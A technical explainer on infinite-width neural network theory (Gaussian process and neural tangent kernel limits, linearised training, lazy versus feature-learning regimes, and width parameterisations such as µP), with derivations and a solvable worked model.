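# Using infinite-width kernel limits to analyse finite trained networks

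## What infinite width does to a network: Gaussian processes and fixed kernels

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and of its parameters $\theta$, the weights and biases. The simplest kind, the fully connected network, passes the input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\sigma$, such as the commonly used ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. Training starts from random parameters and changes them by gradient descent, which takes small steps to lower a loss, a measure of the mismatch between the outputs and the known targets. Because $f$ depends on $\theta$ in a complicated, nonlinear way, there is usually no formula for the result of training.

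The width of a network is the number $N$ of neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output). As $N$ grows without bound, under a suitable scaling of the weights, the randomly initialised network becomes a draw from a Gaussian process. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that gradient descent on all the weights then becomes kernel regression, which has a closed-form solution. Real networks have finite width, so both results are approximations for them, and how well they apply depends largely on the theorems' exact assumptions.

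### Kernels, kernel regression and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. It must be symmetric, and the matrix of its values over all pairs from any finite list of inputs must have no negative eigenvalues. Every kernel can be written as an inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ of feature vectors, which may have infinitely many entries.

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,k(x,x_i)$. Write $X$ for the $n$ training inputs, $y$ for their targets, $k(X,X)$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of similarities among them and $k(x,X)$ for the row of similarities between $x$ and each of them. Requiring the prediction to hit every target gives $k(X,X)\,c=y$, and so

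$$\hat f(x)=k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,y .$$

With a single training point, the prediction is $y_1\,k(x,x_1)/k(x_1,x_1)$, which equals $y_1$ at $x_1$ and moves away from $y_1$ as the similarity changes. Adding a small multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix before inverting it gives kernel ridge regression, which no longer fits the targets exactly. The whole computation is one matrix inversion, whose running time grows as $n^3$.

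A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean and covariance functions determine it completely, and the covariance function is a kernel. If the mean is zero and we observe the function's values $y$ at the inputs $X$, conditioning on those values gives another Gaussian process, called the posterior. The posterior mean is the kernel regression formula above with the covariance function as $k$, so the two methods make the same predictions, but the Gaussian process also gives a variance for each one.

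### Why a random wide network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where each neuron $i$ has its own independent random input weights $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$ with mean zero and variance one. For a fixed input this is a sum of $N$ independent, identically distributed terms divided by $\sqrt N$, which is exactly the setting of the central limit theorem. The sum therefore tends to a Gaussian. The outputs at several inputs form a sum of $N$ independent vectors, so they become jointly Gaussian, and that is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal published this argument in 1996. The covariance,

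$$\Sigma(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big],$$

is the NNGP kernel, short for neural network Gaussian process. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, works through the same one-layer case and points out that this covariance is correct at every width, not only in the limit. What changes with $N$ is the shape of the distribution around it: the leading non-Gaussian correction, a fourth-order correlation between outputs, shrinks as $1/N$.

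Deeper networks need one more step, because neurons in the second hidden layer all take input from the same first layer and so are not independent at finite width. Jacot and colleagues handle this by induction. With the activations of the last hidden layer held fixed, the output is a sum of those activations with Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian. Its covariance between two inputs is the product of each neuron's activations at those inputs, averaged over the layer. That average is random, but by the law of large numbers it converges to its expectation as the layer widens. In the limit, the covariance no longer depends on the particular activations, so the output is Gaussian without conditioning on them.

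Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, and separately Alexander Matthews and colleagues, extended Neal's result to deep networks in 2018. Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, restate the Matthews theorem, whose conditions are mild. The activation function must be continuous and grow no faster than linearly, the inputs must form a fixed countable set, and the hidden widths may grow in any pattern as long as the smallest goes to infinity. Researchers have since found the same limit in convolutional networks, where the number of channels replaces $N$, and in attention networks, where the number of heads does.

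So far the network has learned nothing. The NNGP kernel depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the training targets.

### How gradient flow moves the outputs

Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, $L=\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$, where $r_i=f(x_i;\theta)-y_i$ is the residual on training example $i$. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It moves the parameters by

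$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, in the training set or not, changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first equation gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K_t(x,x_i)\,r_i,\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, and it measures how far a training step on one of them shifts the output on the other. Applying the equation to the training inputs themselves, and writing $K(t)$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of NTK values among them, gives the equation on which everything later rests:

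$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-K(t)\,r .$$

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) state this equation as a lemma in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* and prove it by differentiation. The derivation does not depend on width, depth or architecture, so the equation holds for any differentiable model of any size. (With the average loss instead of the sum, the same dynamics run $n$ times slower. With another loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces $r$ on the right-hand side.) The squared length of the residual therefore changes at the rate $-2\,r^\top K(t)\,r$, which is never positive. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K(t)$ stays above some $\lambda>0$, the training error falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

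At finite width, though, the equation is almost no help in predicting $r$. The prediction requires $K(t)$, which depends on the current parameters, and those depend on the random initialisation and the whole course of training. One would therefore have to train the network to find $K(t)$.

Width removes both difficulties, and the one-hidden-layer network shows how. Its NTK is

$$K_t(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x')+a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

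The first term in the bracket comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights. At initialisation the whole expression is an average of $N$ independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expectation as $N \to \infty$. The first term in the bracket averages to the NNGP kernel $\Sigma$.

During training, the gradient with respect to any single weight carries a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, so each weight moves by roughly $1/\sqrt N$ over a fixed time. The output still changes by an amount of order one, because it sums $N$ such movements, each multiplied by a further $1/\sqrt N$. But the NTK is an average, so if each of its terms shifts by about $1/\sqrt N$, the kernel shifts by no more than that. For large $N$, the kernel therefore barely changes while the network fits the data.

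The lower layers also learn in the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues stress that the change in each hidden neuron vanishes as its layer widens, but the combined effect of these changes on the output does not, so the lower layers contribute their own term to the limiting kernel. The hidden representations nevertheless keep their random initial values. Halverson presents this as the main complaint against the limit, because information passes from training points to test points through a kernel that nothing inside the network can alter. This result comes from the $1/\sqrt N$ scaling, not from infinite width alone. Dividing the last sum by $N$ instead, with learning rates raised to match, gives a different limit in which the features change.

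### The linearised network

A frozen NTK is the same thing as a network that is linear in its parameters. The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f^{\rm lin}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

It is still as nonlinear in $x$ as the original network, but its gradient never changes, so its NTK is $K_0$ forever and $dr/dt=-K(0)\,r$ has the solution $r(t)=e^{-K(0)t}r(0)$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, write out what follows on the training inputs and at an arbitrary input $x$:

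$$f^{\rm lin}_t(X)=y+e^{-K(0)t}\big(f_0(X)-y\big),$$

$$f^{\rm lin}_t(x)=f_0(x)+K_0(x,X)\,K(0)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(0)t}\big)\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

With the initial outputs $f_0$ and the initial NTK, one can evaluate these at any training time without running gradient descent. For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the matrix $(I-\eta K(0))^s$ replaces the exponential after $s$ steps. This matrix shrinks as $s$ grows only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K(0)$, so the kernel also determines the largest stable learning rate.

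As $t$ goes to infinity the exponential vanishes. The network then fits every training target, and at a new input it predicts

$$f^{\rm lin}_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K_0(x,X)\,K(0)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

If the initial function were zero, this would be exactly kernel regression with the kernel $K_0$. Otherwise, the initial function adds a random term to the predictions at test points, however long training lasts, and that term causes the variance between networks trained from different seeds.

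### The limit theorems and their conditions

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks. By the first, the NTK at initialisation converges in probability to a deterministic kernel, the limiting NTK, written $K^*$ here. It depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters, and the only condition on the activation is a bounded slope, which the ReLU satisfies. By the second, the NTK stays at $K^*$ throughout training. Its conditions are longer:

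- Weights start as independent standard normal draws, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the width of the layer before it.
- The activation function has a bounded slope and a bounded second derivative. The ReLU has a kink at zero and falls outside, although Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness assumption dispensable and used ReLU networks in their own experiments.
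- The training set is finite and stays the same while the width grows.
- The algorithm is gradient flow on the whole training set, with no finite steps and no random minibatches.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, added up over the run, stays bounded in probability as the width grows. Squared loss meets this condition because the residual only shrinks.
- The training time $T$ is fixed first and the width goes to infinity afterwards. Convergence is uniform up to $T$.
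- The hidden layers become infinite one at a time, the first layer first. Jacot and colleagues expected the result to survive if all grew together, but their proof takes the sequential route.

Kernel regression with $K^*$ also requires an invertible kernel matrix. The matrix has been proved invertible for distinct inputs on the unit sphere when the network has at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function.

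Later proofs relaxed several of the listed assumptions. Lee and colleagues treat ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate below a threshold set by the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $K^*$. They let all hidden layers grow together and show that the network's trajectory stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ of the linearised network's. Their result also covers the standard parameterisation, in which the initial weights themselves shrink with width, once the learning rate is rescaled to match.

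The theorems of Arora and colleagues are of a different kind, because they concern finite networks. The first is about initialisation. For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and a pair of inputs of length at most one, the NTK lies within $(L+1)\epsilon$ of its limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as soon as every hidden width exceeds a constant times

$$\frac{L^6}{\epsilon^4}\,\log\frac{L}{\delta}.$$

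The widths need not grow in any particular order. The second theorem covers a ReLU network with equal hidden widths, trained to convergence by gradient flow on squared loss. At any given test input of unit length, the outputs of the trained network and kernel regression with $K^*$ differ by at most $\epsilon$, with high probability over the starting weights, if the width exceeds some polynomial in the number of training examples, the depth, $1/\lambda_0$ and a few other quantities. Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix.

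In that theorem, Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small constant $\kappa$ to get rid of the leftover initial function. The random part of the trained predictor shrinks in proportion to $\kappa$, while the kernel regression part is unchanged at convergence. But the NTK shrinks as $\kappa^2$, so training is slower, and the weights have to move about $1/\kappa$ times as far to fit the same targets. The linear approximation gets worse as the weights move farther, so the required width grows with $1/\kappa$.

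Arora and colleagues described the two earlier proofs as limited to finite training time. That is true of Jacot's theorem, but for Lee's it depends on the version. The one that Eilers and colleagues restate covers all training times, including infinity, if the inputs have length at most one and the limiting kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue.

### Two Gaussian predictors that are easy to confuse

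Infinite width attaches two Gaussian distributions to the same architecture and the same data, and papers sometimes slide between them. One is Bayesian. Treat the random initial network as a prior over functions, which in the limit is a Gaussian process with covariance $\Sigma$, and condition on the training targets. The posterior at a test input $x$ has

$$\text{mean } B\,y,\qquad \text{variance } \Sigma(x,x)-B\,\Sigma(X,x),\qquad B=\Sigma(x,X)\,\Sigma(X,X)^{-1}.$$

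The other is the distribution of outputs over networks that start from different random weights and then undergo gradient descent. From the solution for the linearised network, each trained output is $A\,y+f_0(x)-A\,f_0(X)$ with $A=K^*(x,X)\,K^*(X,X)^{-1}$. The initial function $f_0$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, so the trained output is Gaussian too, with

$$\text{mean } A\,y,\qquad \text{variance } \Sigma(x,x)-2A\,\Sigma(X,x)+A\,\Sigma(X,X)\,A^\top .$$

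In this distribution, the NTK determines how training changes the function, and the NNGP kernel describes the function at initialisation. Lee and colleagues, who derived the distribution, note that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, so gradient descent on a wide network does not perform Bayesian inference even in the infinite-width limit. The posterior variance is the smallest variance that $f_0(x)-C f_0(X)$ can have over all choices of coefficients $C$, and $C=B$ attains it. The trained ensemble uses $C=A$ instead, so its variance is at least as large as the posterior variance at every test input.

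The two coincide when gradient descent trains only the last layer and leaves the others at their random initial values. The limiting NTK then has only the last layer's term, which is $\Sigma$, so $A=B$ and each trained network is an exact sample from the posterior. They also coincide when the two kernels are proportional, as they are when the activation function is the identity and the network has no biases.

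A third object is the posterior obtained by taking the NTK as the covariance of a Gaussian process prior and conditioning on the data. Jacot and colleagues observe that its mean, $A\,y$, is the right mean for trained networks. Its variance, $K^*(x,x)-A\,K^*(X,x)$, generally differs from both the spread of a trained ensemble and the Bayesian uncertainty of the network.

Which one to use depends on how the network was trained. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) connect the Bayesian posterior to Langevin training, which is gradient descent with added noise, run until the weights reach an equilibrium distribution. The NNGP predictor is the limit of that posterior when the network is wide and the training examples are few, while deterministic gradient flow leads to the NTK. The formula with both kernels applies to error bars on an ensemble of networks trained by plain gradient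 descent to low loss.

### What the equivalence licenses

The equation $dr/dt=-K(t)\,r$ and the solution for the linearised network are identities that hold at any width, so they can be used without checking. Other statements above are asymptotic, namely that $K(0)$ approaches $K^*$ and $K(t)$ stays near $K(0)$ as the width goes to infinity. These mean only that for every tolerance some width is enough, which by itself implies nothing about a network of width 512.

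A finite-width bound could close that gap if its numbers were usable, but those in the published bounds are not. For three hidden layers and a relative error of 10 per cent in the kernel's value at a unit-length input paired with itself, the factor $L^6/\epsilon^4$ in the initialisation bound of Arora and colleagues is about 7.3 million neurons per layer, before the logarithm and an unspecified constant. The theorem for training to convergence does not specify the polynomial. These widths are sufficient but may be far from necessary, so narrower networks can track their kernels closely, but the theorem does not establish that a particular one does.

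The order of limits also matters. All these results apply to a fixed training set as the width grows. A network with about as many training examples as neurons may be closer to a limit in which both numbers go to infinity in proportion. Helias and colleagues study feature learning in that limit.

What remains is to control the error for the network in hand. Part of it is avoidable: computing $K(0)$ from the actual starting weights, in place of $K^*$, removes the discrepancy at initialisation. The movement of the kernel during training is harder. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change in the NTK matrix over the run, measured as the spectral norm of $K(t)-K(0)$, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K(0)$. Subtracting the linearised residual equation from the true one shows that the gap between the two residuals decays at a rate of at least $\lambda$, while the moving kernel feeds it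 at a rate of at most $\Delta\,\|r(0)\|$. Under gradient flow the gap on the training points therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}\,\|r(0)\| .$$

The change in the kernel must therefore be small relative to the kernel's smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$, not just small in absolute terms. Changes in the similarities $K_t(x,X)$ also affect the prediction at a test point $x$. When the training set contains near-duplicates, $\lambda$ is tiny and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The only way to check the linear approximation is then to train the network and its linearised version side by side and compare their outputs.

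## Working out from the training recipe which limit applies

The training recipe gives a good first estimate of how far a network's kernel will move, though only training the network can establish it. Networks range from the fixed-kernel regime of the limit theorems, which researchers often call lazy training, to the feature-learning or rich regime, in which the hidden representations change substantially and the NTK changes with them. Where a network falls in this range depends largely on its width, its parameterisation (the rule for how initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rates change with width), any constant that multiplies its output, and the sizes of its initial weights and targets. A model small enough to solve by hand shows that width alone does not determine the regime.

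### A network small enough to solve

Take one hidden layer of $N$ neurons with the identity as activation function, and a single training input $x=1$ with target $y$. The output is

$$f=\frac{a\cdot w}{\sqrt N},$$

where the vector $w$ holds the input weights and $a$ the output weights. Start from weights with $|a|^2=|w|^2=N$, the average for standard normal draws, and with $a\cdot w=0$, so that $f=0$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $w/\sqrt N$, and with respect to $w$ it is $a/\sqrt N$. With only one input, the NTK is a single number, $K=(|a|^2+|w|^2)/N$, and it starts at $K_0=2$.

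Gradient flow on the squared loss, with residual $r=f-y$, moves the weights by $da/dt=-r\,w/\sqrt N$ and $dw/dt=-r\,a/\sqrt N$. The output and the kernel therefore change at the rates

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K\,r,\qquad \frac{dK}{dt}=-\frac{4}{N}\,r f .$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both time and the residual and leaves $K\,dK=(4/N)\,f\,df$. Integrating from the start gives

$$K^2=K_0^2+\frac{4f^2}{N}.$$

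At the end of training, $f=y$. With $N=100$ and $y=1$, the kernel ends at $\sqrt{4.04}\approx2.01$, a growth of 0.5 per cent, and kernel regression with the initial kernel describes the trained network very well. If a network with the same width and starting weights is trained on $y=10$ instead, the kernel ends at $\sqrt 8\approx2.83$, a growth of 41 per cent. Limiting the growth to 0.5 per cent for $y=10$ would require a width of 10,000.

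The relation between $K$ and $f$ holds for any loss, because replacing $r$ with another loss derivative changes both rates by the same factor. It therefore applies to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Their output on a correctly classified example keeps growing for as long as training continues, so the output at the stopping time replaces $y$.

Now divide by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$, and multiply the learning rate by $N$ so that the output still learns at the same speed. With that factor included, the kernel is again $(|a|^2+|w|^2)/N$ and again starts at 2, but $dK/dt=-4\,r f$, and so

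$$K^2=K_0^2+4f^2 .$$

With a target of $y=1$, the kernel now grows by 41 per cent at width 100, at width one million and in the limit. This is called mean-field scaling, a term from statistical physics, because in the limit one follows the distribution of the neurons' weights instead of individual neurons. The kernel changes because the output multiplier is smaller, so the weights must travel farther, as they must with the small output constant of Arora and colleagues. Under gradient flow, the higher learning rate changes only the speed; without it, the weights would follow the same path $N$ times more slowly.

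Two more items fit into the same calculation. Let $\alpha$, the output scale, multiply the output $a\cdot w/\sqrt N$, and let $\lambda$ multiply the initial weights. Repeating the steps gives

$$\frac{K}{K_0}=\sqrt{1+\rho^2},\qquad \rho=\frac{|y|}{\alpha\,\lambda^2\sqrt N}.$$

All five items affect the result only through $\rho$. Mean-field scaling is the case $\alpha=1/\sqrt N$, where the width cancels. The kernel grows by 0.5 per cent at $\rho=0.1$, by 12 per cent at $\rho=0.5$ and about tenfold at $\rho=10$.

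### Laziness comes from scale

A general network has no such exact solution, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a criterion for any differentiable model. Write $h(\theta)$ for the vector of outputs on the training inputs, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ for its first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss $L$ by a relative amount of about $\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2/L$. The same step changes $Dh$ by a relative amount of at most $\eta\,\|\nabla L\|\,\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|$. Training is lazy when the loss falls a long way while $Dh$ hardly changes, which means that the first quantity must be much larger than the second. For squared loss, and leaving out constant factors, the condition becomes

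$$\kappa=\|h(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll1 ,$$

the initial error times the size of the second derivative, over the squared size of the first.

In the model above, the initial error is $y$ (taken as positive). The squared size of the first derivative is $(|a|^2+|w|^2)/N=2$. The second derivative links each $a_i$ only to its own $w_i$, with strength $1/\sqrt N$, so its size is $1/\sqrt N$. Hence

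$$\kappa=\frac{y}{2\sqrt N},$$

which is 0.05 for $y=1$ and 0.5 for $y=10$ at width 100. Under mean-field scaling the first derivative has squared size $2/N$ and the second has size $1/N$, so $\kappa=y/2$ at every width. In both versions the exact kernel growth is $\sqrt{1+4\kappa^2}$, so the criterion orders the cases correctly here.

Interpreting $\kappa$ takes more care on a real dataset. There, $\|Dh\|^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of the initial NTK matrix, and the derivation treats the whole initial error as if it lay along the matching eigenvector. Components of the error with small eigenvalues give weaker gradients, and the weights must travel farther to remove them, so a small $\kappa$ is weaker evidence of laziness when the eigenvalues span a wide range. Training length also matters, because Chizat and colleagues' theorem for squared loss bounds the gap between the network and its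 linearisation, relative to the initial error, by a quantity of the same form as $\kappa$ times the square of the number of steps. After 100 steps that factor is 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for a $\kappa$ of 0.05. A large $\kappa$ does not rule out laziness either, since a small $\kappa$ is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one.

Width does not appear in the definition of $\kappa$. Multiplying any model whose initial output is zero by $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues show that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move by order $1/\alpha$ and the trained outputs differ from those of the linearised model by order $1/\alpha$. They conclude that lazy training results from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, and that almost any parametric model can undergo it. In the worked model with two neurons, $\alpha=30$ and $y=1$, the kernel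 grows by 0.03 per cent. Wide networks under the $1/\sqrt N$ rule are lazy because that rule makes the scale large relative to what each neuron has to contribute. For networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues find that any output multiplier that shrinks more slowly than $1/N$ leads to the lazy regime as the width grows, and that $1/N$ is the critical rate.

The condition on the initial output matters in practice because a random network's output is usually not zero. A large $\alpha$ magnifies this output, so the initial error grows with $\alpha$ and cancels the benefit. One remedy is to subtract the initial function and train $\alpha\,[f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)]$. Another is to duplicate every hidden neuron at initialisation and give the copy the opposite output weight.

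The size of the initial weights also changes the effective output scale. If multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$, as in a ReLU network with $q$ layers of weights and no biases, then starting from weights $\lambda$ times as large is equivalent to an output scale of $\lambda^q$. In such a network with ten layers of weights, making the initial weights 10 per cent larger raises the effective scale by a factor of about 2.6.

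*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a demonstration by Chizat and colleagues. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons generates targets for two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" network with 200 ReLU neurons and an output multiplier of $\alpha/200$ learns to match them. With $\alpha=0.1$, the student's weight vectors grow considerably and their directions cluster around the teacher's three. With $\alpha=30$, the lazy run, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move. Only the multiplier differs between the two runs. Here $\alpha$ multiplies a mean-field factor of $1/N$. In the worked model's convention, where the baseline is $1/\sqrt N$, the two values become about 0.007 and 2.1, so the lazy run has nearly the ordinary NTK scaling. Papers differ on this convention, so a quoted value of $\alpha$ means little unless the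 convention is also given.

In 2019, Chizat and colleagues ran the same test on VGG-11, a convolutional network, using the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs. They subtracted the initial function and raised $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$ in factors of ten. Test accuracy fell and then levelled off. To check that the network was becoming linear, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training, which approaches 100 per cent under linearisation. Slow optimisation explains part of the loss in accuracy, because the linearised networks were so badly conditioned that they did not fit even their training data. The sweep therefore shows more clearly that $\alpha$ moves a real convolutional network into the lazy regime than how good the kernel is. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists,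 still describes practical networks as often far from the lazy limit.

### Which parameterisations keep a fixed kernel

A parameterisation usually sets a separate scale for each layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify all the rules that set these scales and the learning rate as powers of the width. For a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, a rule consists of exponents $a_l$ and $b_l$ for each layer $l$, and a single exponent $c$. Layer $l$ uses the weight matrix $W^l=N^{-a_l}w^l$, where the entries of $w^l$ are the trainable parameters. They are initialised from a normal distribution with standard deviation $N^{-b_l}$, and the learning rate is proportional to $N^{-c}$.

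The quantity that decides the regime is the exponent $p$ for which training changes each neuron in the last hidden layer by an amount of order $N^{-p}$. (Yang and Hu write it $r$, which is already the residual here.) It follows from counting factors of $N$ in one update of layer $l$:

- The learning rate contributes $N^{-c}$.
- The multiplier enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the new weights act on an input, and contributes $N^{-2a_l}$.
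- The gradient arriving from above has the size of the last layer's weights. Their initial part has size $N^{-(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1})}$ and their learned part $N^{-(2a_{L+1}+c)}$, and the larger of the two counts.
- The update acts on $N$ neurons in the layer below, whose contributions add up coherently, so there is a factor $N$. The first layer lacks this factor because its input has a fixed number of entries.

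The layer with the largest effect dominates, which gives

$$p=\min(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1},\;2a_{L+1}+c)+c-1+\min_{l\le L}\big(2a_l+\mathbb 1[l=1]\big).$$

For a middle layer under the NTK rule, the last layer's weights contribute a factor of $N^{-1/2}$, the multipliers contribute $N^{-1}$, and the sum contributes $N$. The features move in proportion to the product of these factors, which is $N^{-1/2}$, so $p=1/2$.

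A rule has no useful limit if it is unstable, meaning that activations or outputs grow without bound as the network widens, or trivial, meaning that the output function never changes. Stability requires $a_1+b_1=0$, $a_l+b_l=1/2$ in the middle layers and $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}\ge1/2$, so that activations and outputs start at a sensible size. It also requires $p\ge0$, $2a_{L+1}+c\ge1$ and $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}+p\ge1$, so that they stay that way during training. The rule is nontrivial if at least one of the last two inequalities is an equality. Yang and Hu prove that the limit of every stable, nontrivial rule either learns features, when $p=0$, or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, when $p>0$, but not both.

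| Parameterisation | First layer $(a,b)$ | Middle layers $(a,b)$ | Last layer $(a,b)$ | $c$ | $p$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate cut as $1/N$ | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | fixed kernel |
| NTK | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 0, 0 | none | 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | feature learning |
| µP | −1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | feature learning |

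Standard parameterisation is the default in PyTorch. It has no explicit multipliers and draws the weights with variance one over the width of the layer below. A linear network with two hidden layers shows why the learning rate has to fall with width. Suppose one gradient step with learning rate $N^{-c}$ updates only the middle matrix. The output then changes by $N^{-c}$ times the squared length of the last layer's weights, which is about one, times the squared length of the first layer's activations, which is proportional to $N$. This change is of order $N^{1-c}$, so it grows without bound as $N$ increases unless $c\ge1$. At $c=1$, the output moves by an amount of order one, but each neuron in the second hidden layer moves by only $N^{-1/2}$. A stable learning rate therefore leads to the fixed-kernel limit. In their 2020 experiments with two-hidden-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, Yang and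 Hu found that the largest usable learning rate fell as $1/N$. They add that the fixed-kernel result concerns the infinite-width limit and does not contradict the feature learning seen in standard networks of finite width.

In *On the Infinite Width Limit of Neural Networks with a Standard Parameterization*, Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) point out that the NTK of a network with the standard parameterization diverges as the width grows, while the largest stable learning rate shrinks to compensate. They write each width as $sN$, where $N$ is the real network's width, and send only $s$ to infinity. The resulting kernel is finite and still depends on the real widths, so a wide layer contributes more to learning than a narrow one, as it does in the actual network. Under the NTK parameterization, the limit does not depend on the layers' relative widths.

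Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parameterisation, µP, which divides the output by a further $\sqrt N$ compared with the standard rule and keeps the learning rate constant. This alone would let the middle layers learn features, but the first layer would barely change. µP therefore also writes the first layer's weights as $\sqrt N$ times trainable numbers that start $\sqrt N$ times smaller, which leaves the initial function unchanged and multiplies the effect of that layer's gradient by $N$. Every hidden layer's update then changes the next activations by an amount that does not depend on width, and µP is the only stable rule that uses all layers fully in this sense. With one hidden layer, µP is the same as mean-field scaling. Adding $\theta$ to every $a_l$ while subtracting $\theta$ from every $b_l$ and $2\theta$ from $c$ never changes the trained function. Setting $\theta=-1/2$ turns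 the mean-field row of the table into the µP row.

The classification implies that in any feature-learning limit of this family, the initial output tends to zero as the width grows. A recipe that keeps random initial outputs of order one at every width therefore has a fixed-kernel limit. However, an initial output that tends to zero does not guarantee feature learning. Dividing the output of the worked model by $N^{3/4}$ sends the initial output to zero, but $\kappa=y/(2N^{1/4})$ also vanishes. It does so very slowly, and is still $y/20$ at width 10,000. The purpose of a network gives another hint, because in a fixed-kernel limit pretraining on one task has no effect on what the network later learns from another.

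Yang and Hu prove the division between feature-learning and kernel limits for plain stochastic gradient descent, with tanh or a smoothed ReLU and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient. For these optimisers, the alternative to feature learning is the "operator regime", a nonlinear version of kernel gradient descent. Ruling out feature learning in a network trained with Adam is therefore not enough to justify the kernel regression formula.

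The classification also assumes that all neurons in a layer have the same scale. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, drop this assumption for one hidden layer with fixed output weights. They multiply neuron $j$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, where the $\lambda_j$ sum to one. A fraction $\gamma$ of this sum is divided equally among all the neurons, and the rest is divided in unequal proportions that stay fixed as the network widens. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the NTK rule. For large networks, they prove that features are learned if and only if $\gamma<1$. In that case, the neurons whose scales do not shrink to zero with width behave like a finite network inside the infinite one, so even the initial NTK stays random at infinite width.

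### Where the crossover falls at finite width

By Yang and Hu's theorem, there is nothing between the two regimes in the limit, but at finite width the transition is gradual. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, mapped this transition by varying width and output scale separately. They trained $\alpha\,[f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)]$, where $f$ is a fully connected network with three hidden layers under the NTK rule. They used 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, which the network had to sort into two groups of classes. Training approximated gradient flow and stopped once the network had classified every training image with a set margin. They varied $\alpha$ over eleven orders of magnitude and trained 10 to 20 networks from different starting weights for each setting.

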